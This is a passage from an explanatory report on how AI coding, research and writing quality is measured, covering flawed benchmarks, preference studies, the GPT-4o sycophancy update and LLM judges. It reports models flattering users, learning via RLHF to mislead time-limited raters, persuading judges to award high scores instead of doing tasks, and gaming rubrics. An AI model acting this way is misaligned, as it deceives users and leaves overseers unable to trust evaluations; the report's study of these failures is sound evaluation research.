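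METR also looked for such mistakes. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's result. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where bad tests should be most common, and the 82 flawed problems it found are 16% of the whole benchmark. With only 27 problems, METR could have found one (4%) by chance even if the true rate was 16%.

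When scores are already high, flawed tests can hide real improvement and reward recall of training data instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one of them required a detail that the model recalled from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions, so they had probably seen that material in training. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, more than the 3.7 points by which GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 may have solved many of them too.

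OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those problems are broken too. Some tests are too strict, and others accept incomplete fixes. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the problems are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones.

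### Evidence from newer models

The newest model in METR's blinded review dates from September 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the review with 2026 models. The closest evidence on improvement comes from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), which tested three generations of Claude on 112 security-patching cases. A weak check tested only whether a known attack still worked after the patch. A stricter one ran the developers' own tests, which better reflect what maintainers wanted. Even with Claude Opus 4.7, 32.7% of the patches that stopped the attack failed the developers' tests.

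The study predicted that scores on the weak check would rise faster than scores on the stricter one. Yet the gap between the two pass rates shrank from 33.9 to 29.5 points, so scores on the stricter check must have risen 4.4 points more. A benchmark that used only the weak check would have greatly overstated how many patches were acceptable, but not how much the models had improved. Both checks are automatic, so the result doesn't cover readability or style.

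In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build the maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain and set the criteria a patch must meet. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the benchmark's release in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100.

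One FrontierCode task is to add a new function that prints every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, so the patch would pass an ordinary test, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the old destination. This is grounds for rejection under FrontierCode's grading.

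The benchmark suggests that maintainability was still a problem for a leading model in mid-2026. It can't replace METR's study, because a language model grades some of the criteria and Lu and colleagues don't compare their scores with ordinary test results for the same patches. The benchmark also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0.

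Counting the AI patches that projects merge in everyday work would take less effort, but acceptance also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches in which coding agents tried to make programs faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent patches accepted 33% of these, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Agents may do better work in some projects, but that can't explain the whole difference, because in the most accepting group, 97% of the merged patches from OpenAI's Codex agent had received no third-party review. A merge rate could therefore rise just because more projects had stopped checking patches.

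### Research judged by the people who posed the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a much more open-ended task than fixing a bug. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

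The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Both reviewers nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned their best ideas after small, weak experiments. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, then concluded that none existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

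The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. That run used up its budget in just over two days but otherwise had much the same problems.

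Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to another approach. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, a bias they disclose. There was also no human baseline like METR's 68%. One would be useful because conference reviews are very inconsistent. In NeurIPS's own experiments, a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain scores as low as 1 and 2.

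The study shows that an agent can complete the technical steps of a project and still produce poor research. Like METR's 24-point gap, this result describes the level of performance, not how it changes. Earlier trial runs of the same model without extended reasoning produced worse papers, but the researchers didn't think them good enough to send to the authors, so no comparable scores exist. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, which could begin to show whether research judgement improves along with engineering.

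## Human preference studies

Researchers usually study work such as cover letters and travel advice by showing people two outputs and asking which is better. They do this because such work has no equivalent of code maintainers or conference reviewers, who apply their professions' existing standards.

### How a paired comparison works

To test a training method, researchers give the same requests to a model trained with the method and one trained without it. For each request, a rater sees the two outputs side by side and picks the better one or declares a tie. The comparison is *blinded*, so the rater doesn't know which model wrote which output. Researchers also randomise which output appears on the left, because position alone can sway a choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the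 rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

Public leaderboards use a similar procedure for finished models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one that runs comparisons during ordinary conversations. Users occasionally get two answers to a question, one from the model they were already using and one from another model, and choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". They can skip a comparison only before they see the answers.

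Researchers usually count a tie as half a win when they calculate a win rate. If a method wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 30, its win rate is 55%. A method that wins 10 and ties 90 has the same win rate, although raters preferred one answer in only 10 comparisons instead of 70. Votes of "both bad" and "both good" also count the same, so a win rate can't show whether either answer was useful.

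A win rate is enough to compare two models. A leaderboard with dozens of models has to combine results from different pairs, and most use the **Bradley-Terry model** to do this. It gives each model a strength, β, and the chance that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)). Reward models use the same formula for single replies.

If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 69% of the time. It puts all the models on one scale, so it can't represent a case in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

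Leaderboards often convert these strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points at the top of Scale AI's leaderboard. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means a win rate of only 53%.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose people really do prefer the outputs of a new training method 55% of the time. A small study could easily miss this. With *n* independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs the true win rate to lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from 50%. This gives

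0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = 784.

Reliably detecting a win rate of 60% takes 196 comparisons, while detecting one of 52% takes 4,900. A study with 50 requests, like the human comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, can reliably detect only a win rate of about 70% or higher.

These figures assume independent comparisons, but ratings of the same pair of outputs aren't independent. If one answer to a request contains an obvious blunder, most raters will reject it, and the fourth rater adds little to what the first three revealed. When *m* people rate each pair and their ratings have a correlation of ρ, the total number of ratings is worth only

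(number of ratings)/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A study with 200 prompts and four raters for each has 800 ratings, which looks like enough. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth 800/1.9 = 421, and the chance of detecting a 55% win rate falls from 80% to about 54%. A researcher who treats the 800 ratings as independent will also find a "significant" difference between two equally good arms about 15% of the time, rather than 5%.

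Hiring more raters can't fix this, because even with unlimited raters, 200 prompts would be equivalent to at most 200/0.3 ≈ 667 independent comparisons. A study with 784 prompts and one rater per prompt would be large enough, with slightly fewer ratings than the original design. Ratings by the same person can also be correlated, so no one person should supply a large share of them.

### Length, formatting and agreement

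Even a large preference study can measure something other than quality. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which often returned plain text without headings or bold type, tended to rank lower. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

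Tone and agreement with the user also affect which replies people prefer. Arena, the leaderboard formerly called LMArena, found that a positive tone raised win rates even without elaborate formatting, while a neutral tone lowered them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that, in a public collection of chat comparisons from Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

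**Style control** is an attempt to remove such influences from a leaderboard. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)),

where z = (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B). Dividing by the total makes the measure proportional. A difference of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The regression estimates γ from all the votes at the same time as the models' strengths. If γ is 1, an answer twice as long as its rival should win about 58% of the time even when the models are equally strong, and the formula credits that advantage to length rather than to the model.

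Li and colleagues also controlled for the number of headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth after a similar correction.

Style control can also remove real gains in quality. Suppose RLVR teaches a model to include a step that readers need, which makes its answers longer and helps them win more often. Style control would attribute part of that improvement to length. The same correction would be right if the model had only learned to pad its answers, but the votes alone can't distinguish the two cases, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be better. It is therefore best to report a training method's win rate both with and without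 style control, and perhaps to run a second comparison in which both models write to a fixed length.

Style control also covers only the features that somebody has thought to measure. In April 2025, Meta entered the Arena with a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025). LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that this model dropped in the rankings once the site also controlled for sentiment and emoji.

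*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warned more generally that developers may fit their models to the leaderboard without meaningfully improving them. For example, a company can test many versions privately and publish the one that scores highest, partly by luck. Arena replied that this adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a win rate of 51.6%, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. This reply addresses luck but not style, because a model that flatters voters will keep winning new votes if they like flattery.

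### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had this problem in a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

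Before release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour:

- Its offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product.
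- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI trusted the users and released the model. Within two days it was clear that this had been a mistake. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday evening and began to restore the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

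In Schultzberg's support-agent example, the A/B test was the measurement a team could trust because it counted resolved problems. OpenAI's A/B tests measured users' approval, which is a proxy for whether they were helped. Training also rewarded approval, so the reward and the tests shared a weakness. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. For example, a person who asks for advice about a reckless plan may welcome encouragement at first but regret it later.

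OpenAI gives no win rates or sample sizes and calls its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. One episode also doesn't show that expert testers are usually right when users disagree with them. OpenAI did conclude that testers' warnings should be able to stop a release. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

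### Raters who cannot check the work

Users can tell whether they enjoyed a conversation, but someone who has three minutes to judge an answer about a long document may have to rely on how convincing it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained for the approval of evaluators in that position. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training with a reward model.

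In the first task, a small model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a *general* reward model, based on Chatbot Arena votes, or a *task-specific* one, based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. In the second task, another model wrote programs and got a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated raters who had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

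The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the programs. Raters had the full passage and three minutes to judge each answer, and ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct and paid raters more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Increase in wrong outputs approved (points) |
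|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved, so a preference study on these outputs would have shown an improvement that didn't exist. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time about a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

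However, the training had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it couldn't have recognised a right answer. The model being trained could therefore learn to sound convincing but not to be right.

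When the researchers supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

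*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that their setup was realistic. They say that people with limited time can't check long documents either, and that many developers shorten their training texts. This is a fair defence of studying weak supervision, but the result is a poor estimate of how often ordinary training misleads people, because the model wasn't given the passage either.

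The finding about the raters holds up better. They had the whole passage and a financial incentive to be accurate, yet they approved many more wrong answers after the training. So human approval can rise without any gain in correctness, at least when people have little time. In the corrected experiment, reward and accuracy rose together once the reward model could compare an answer with its source, which is encouraging.

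### How persuasive current models are

Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that much stronger models can now persuade people more effectively than expert humans. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic. The AI models moved opinions a further 4.6 points.

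The AI's advantage came largely from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI then did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

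Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. If people comparing two research reports respond the same way, they may prefer the one with more claims, whether or not the claims are correct.

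Rating a report is a different task, though. These participants discussed politics with a model instructed to persuade them, and nobody paid them to verify anything. A professional who checks sources should do better. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions rather than preferences between texts, but the decline is a reason to ask some raters to judge the texts again after their first impression has faded.

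### Are the preferences stable?

A second verdict is also useful because the first may not reflect a settled opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF reflects genuine preferences, borrows the term **non-attitude** from research on opinion polls. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when pollsters repeated a question months later. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

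The researchers looked for similar behaviour in two datasets in which people rated AI output on a 100-point scale. They paired similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In a dataset of chat replies, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% in a dataset about harmful requests. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

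The 35.7% figure probably overstates the problem, because four of the seven pairs of harmful requests differed in meaning, and a consistent rater should have scored the two requests differently. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also classify 57% of one set of inconsistencies as non-attitudes. That set contains only 44 cases, all chosen because the ratings disagreed, so the 57% doesn't apply to ratings in general.

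Wu found a more surprising kind of instability. Fifty crowd workers chose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for an explanation showed the reply they had *rejected* as the one they had chosen. The workers missed 91% of these swaps and often praised the reply they had just turned down. But the page showed only one reply, so they may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, even if they had a reason for choosing it. Some of the explanations still matched the original choice.

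Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a good reply from defenders of preference data, which is that an unstable choice can still contain information. If someone prefers A to B three times out of four, they have a weak preference for A, and a statistical model can treat the fourth choice as noise. Averaging many ratings should then recover the right answer.

For a comparison of two methods, this reply is largely correct. Suppose raters have a real preference in 80% of comparisons, favoring the new method in 60% of those, and guess at random in the other 20%. The observed win rate will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. Random guessing makes the improvement look smaller, so the study needs about 56% more comparisons to detect it. But it doesn't create an improvement where there is none.

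Averaging does not cancel errors that lean in one direction. In the dataset about harmful requests, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. A preference for longer answers is also such an error, and collecting more votes would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

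### Experts and crowd workers

The available agreement figures support only a modest advantage for using experts, and they concern chat replies rather than essays or reports. Wu's crowd workers agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's collection 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the original collection, Anthropic's own researchers and its paid annotators agreed 63% of the time.

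Raters who are usually right can still disagree often. If two people each pick the better reply 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. Agreement of 56% corresponds to two people who are each right about 67% of the time. This calculation assumes that one reply is better, which may be false for a poem. The two groups also did somewhat different tasks, and AI researchers aren't experts on prose, so we can't tell from these figures how much better an editor would be at judging essays.

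High agreement doesn't guarantee good judgement either. When students judged programs for Wen and colleagues, their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). The students shared some mistakes, probably because they checked programs in similar ways.

Who should rate a response depends on the attribute being judged. A client can judge better than a lawyer whether a contract summary is clear to clients, but only someone who can read the contract can tell whether the summary is accurate. For a novel, the tastes of editors and ordinary readers may differ without either group being wrong. If they do, a study that averages their votes would report a win rate that doesn't describe either group's preferences.

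### Designing a study that supports the quality claim

To test the earlier claim that RLVR on mathematics and code makes a model's contract summaries clearer to practising lawyers and no less accurate, researchers would draw a random sample of the contracts that lawyers actually ask about. To detect a 55% win rate, they would need about 784 contracts if one lawyer rates each pair of summaries. The sample should reflect real use because the mix of tasks can determine the result. When Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, thinking helped on harder prompts but made little difference on easier ones, which were much more common. A study that used only hard prompts would have reported a benefit that most users would rarely see.

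The lawyers need enough time to read the contract as well as the summaries. To check that they read both, the researchers could insert errors into a few extra summaries and count how many the lawyers catch. If the lawyers miss most of them, their judgments of accuracy are unreliable.

The study needs separate questions about clarity and accuracy, and the claim about accuracy also needs a margin chosen in advance. With 784 comparisons, the 95% interval around a win rate extends about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the lawyers find the new model's summaries more accurate in half of the comparisons, the study can rule out a true win rate below about 46.5%, but it can't prove that accuracy is exactly the same.

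Finally, the lawyers should rate perhaps 100 of the pairs again a few weeks later, with the two summaries in the opposite positions. If they repeat 90 of the 100 choices, that is what we would expect if they had firm preferences in 80 cases and flipped a coin in the other 20. An observed win rate of 58% for clarity would then imply a win rate of about 60% in the cases where the lawyers had a real preference. If they repeat only 55 choices, most of the votes are close to guesses, and the researchers should improve the question or the instructions before collecting more.

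## Language models as judges

At half an hour per contract, a lawyer would need almost 400 hours to make the 784 comparisons of contract summaries. A language model can make them in minutes at a tiny fraction of the cost, so most of the training experiments above relied on model judges for their open-ended scores. A judge that is often wrong can still compare two training methods fairly if it is equally accurate about both. But if it is more lenient towards one method, its scores can show an improvement where quality has fallen.

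### What a judge sees and returns

Researchers give the judge instructions, the original request and at least one output. They use five main protocols and sometimes combine them.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | One output | A number, for example from 0 to 9 |
| Paired comparison | Two outputs for the same request | The better output, or a tie |
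| Rubric | One output and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion, which the researchers add up |
| Comparison with a reference | One output and an answer that experts consider good | How well the output matches the reference |
| Panel | Any of the above, shown to several judges | One verdict per judge, which the researchers average or count as votes |

Scoring an output on its own takes only one call to the judge, but many outputs get the same score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) got finer scores by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the output gets 7.4.

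In a paired comparison, the judge doesn't have to keep to a constant scale, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. Ranking six answers to one question takes 15 comparisons, or 30 if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

A rubric for a contract summary might require it to name the parties, give the notice period and point out unusual liabilities. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges contradicted themselves about 16% less often when they wrote their own rubric before comparing answers. But a judge can apply a poor rubric consistently. Comparing outputs with a reference answer works well when every good output must contain the same facts, but for an essay it may penalise a good argument that the reference doesn't make.

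### How a judge can reverse a result

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each output. Let q be the share of an arm's outputs that are good. The judge's **sensitivity**, Se, is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its **specificity**, Sp, is the share of bad outputs it rejects. It correctly accepts a share q × Se of all outputs and wrongly accepts a share (1 − q) × (1 − Sp), so

observed pass rate = q × Se + (1 − q) × (1 − Sp).

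If Se and Sp are the same in both arms, subtracting one arm's pass rate from the other's gives

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 measures 70% of the true difference in quality. If training lowers the share of good responses from 60% to 58%, the judge's pass rate also falls, but only from 62.0% to 60.6%.

Now suppose that the judge's specificity is still 0.80 for the control model but only 0.65 for the trained one:

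- control: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 62.0%
- trained: 0.58 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.35 = 66.9%

Quality fell by 2 points, but the score rose by 4.9. A much smaller difference in the judge's accuracy would also have made this loss look like a gain, since any specificity below about 0.77 for the trained model is enough. Judging more outputs wouldn't correct this error.

The error can also hide a real improvement. In an example from Schultzberg, a change to the support agent raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge's specificity is 0.95 for both versions of the agent, but its sensitivity falls from 0.90 for the old version to 0.87 for the new one, so its scores show a drop of 0.25 points. If a team knew only that the judge's error rates differed by at most 3 points between the two versions, it could conclude only that the true effect lay between −3.8 and +3.2 points.

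The formula also works for paired comparisons, where q is the trained model's true win rate, Se is how often the judge is right when the trained model's output is better, and Sp is how often it is right when the control's is better. If q is 48%, Se is 85% and Sp is 75%, the measured win rate is 53.8%.

### Why training can change the judge's accuracy

The judge's accuracy can change even if the judge stays the same. Suppose half of the control model's bad outputs contain blatant errors, which the judge catches 95% of the time, and half contain subtle errors, which it catches 65% of the time. Its specificity is the average, 80%. If training removes the blatant errors but slightly increases the number of subtle ones, specificity falls to 65%, as in the example above.

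This could happen with any training method, because the easiest errors to detect are often the easiest to train away. Training with a reward model makes this worse by reinforcing bad outputs that score well and discouraging those that score poorly, so the bad outputs that remain tend to be ones a grader will miss. Human raters in the study by Wen and colleagues also approved more wrong answers after the model was trained this way.

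*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured uneven errors of this kind, although between prompts rather than training methods. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Some prompts pressed the model, for example by insisting that the film was real. An automatic scorer, which passed unclear cases to a language model, decided whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 answers, but it wrongly flagged 2.6% of sound answers under one prompt and 33.3% under another.

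Those two rates come from only 38 and 21 answers, and the error rates did not differ significantly across the prompts. A comparison on 300 matched cases provides stronger evidence. By the scorer's labels, a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral message. By the reference rater's labels, the rise was only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The two estimates differed by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference rater was also a language model. A second model agreed with its 2.3-point estimate, but no person checked the labels.

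### When the judge resembles the reward

The risk is greatest when the same model supplies the reward and grades the results. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied this using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained other models to earn high scores from those judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, their scores kept rising during training while the scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. A researcher who used the same small judge for training and evaluation would have seen only the rising scores.

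When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too. But Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that, instead of doing the task, the models had learned to persuade the judge that they deserved a high score. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a set of creative writing requests, GPT-4.1 preferred the outputs of a small Llama model trained this way to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That placed the Llama model above much stronger models such as o4-mini. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so GPT-4.1 was not an unrelated judge.

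In the ordinary kind of validation, on a fixed set of answers, the judges that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly better than those that didn't. Yet training against the two kinds of judge had very different results. High agreement on existing outputs therefore doesn't show that a judge will stay accurate when a model is trained against it.

Even a separate judge may share the reward model's weaknesses. Yin and colleagues reduced this risk by using a second judge from another developer. Judges may also favour text like their own. Schultzberg cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models recognise and prefer their own writing. If a developer trains one arm on text written by Claude and then uses Claude as the judge, the trained arm may win partly because it sounds like Claude.

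Models can exploit rubrics too. If a rubric gives a point for mentioning termination in a summary, a model can earn it by writing that "the contract contains provisions on termination", without telling the client what those provisions are. Liu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, but models trained with these judges still did poorly by gpt-oss-120b's standard. When training has used a rubric, the evaluation should include criteria that the training never rewarded.

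### How often judges agree with people

Researchers often validate a judge by how often it agrees with human labels. Some of that agreement is luck, so they also calculate Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, which contains experts' preferences between chat answers, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa. It agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51.

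Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie). If chance agreement is one in three, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the 85% figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.51 would correspond to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons, so the judges may often pick a winner when people see no difference.

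A judge can also be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it repeated a task (reliability of 0.992). But when it saw every pair in both orders, answers in one position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no such bias. A judge's quality depends on the task too. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

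Norman and colleagues found that the judges had almost no preference for longer answers, which is encouraging because length strongly affects human votes. However, they used a single prompt for paired comparisons and switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so judges may behave differently in other settings.

Comparing two versions of one model is harder than comparing a strong model with a weak one, because the outputs are more alike. Feng and colleagues had judges compare six answers from the same model to each of 650 questions. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases when the order of the answers changed. Human raters were inconsistent about a third of the time on complex tasks, so replacing the model with a single human judge wouldn't solve the problem.

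Creative writing is even harder to judge. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,480 pairs of stories, each pair written by Reddit users for the same prompt. The preferred story in each pair was the one with clearly more upvotes. The researchers balanced the pairs by length and required the preferred story to be the newer one, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, picked the preferred story 73% of the time. Models trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%. Training these models to reason before choosing lowered their accuracy to 72%.

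Upvotes also reflect the tastes and habits of one online community. Fein and colleagues therefore tested a trained judge on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the story the judge scored highest for each prompt with the one it scored lowest. The workers chose the higher-scored story only 56.4% of the time, though the choice should have been easy if the scores measured what they liked. Newer models may be better judges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, but a high score on Reddit stories wouldn't establish that.

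At these levels, even a judge that is equally accurate about both methods greatly shrinks the measured difference between them. If people prefer a new method's stories 55% of the time and the judge matches their choice 73% of the time, the measured win rate is 52.3%. Detecting that difference takes about 3,700 comparisons instead of 784, which is practical with a model as the judge. But a slight bias toward the old method could easily hide the effect. If the judge is right 73% of the time when the new method's story is better and 78% of the time when the old one's is, the measured win rate is 50%.

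### Panels of judges

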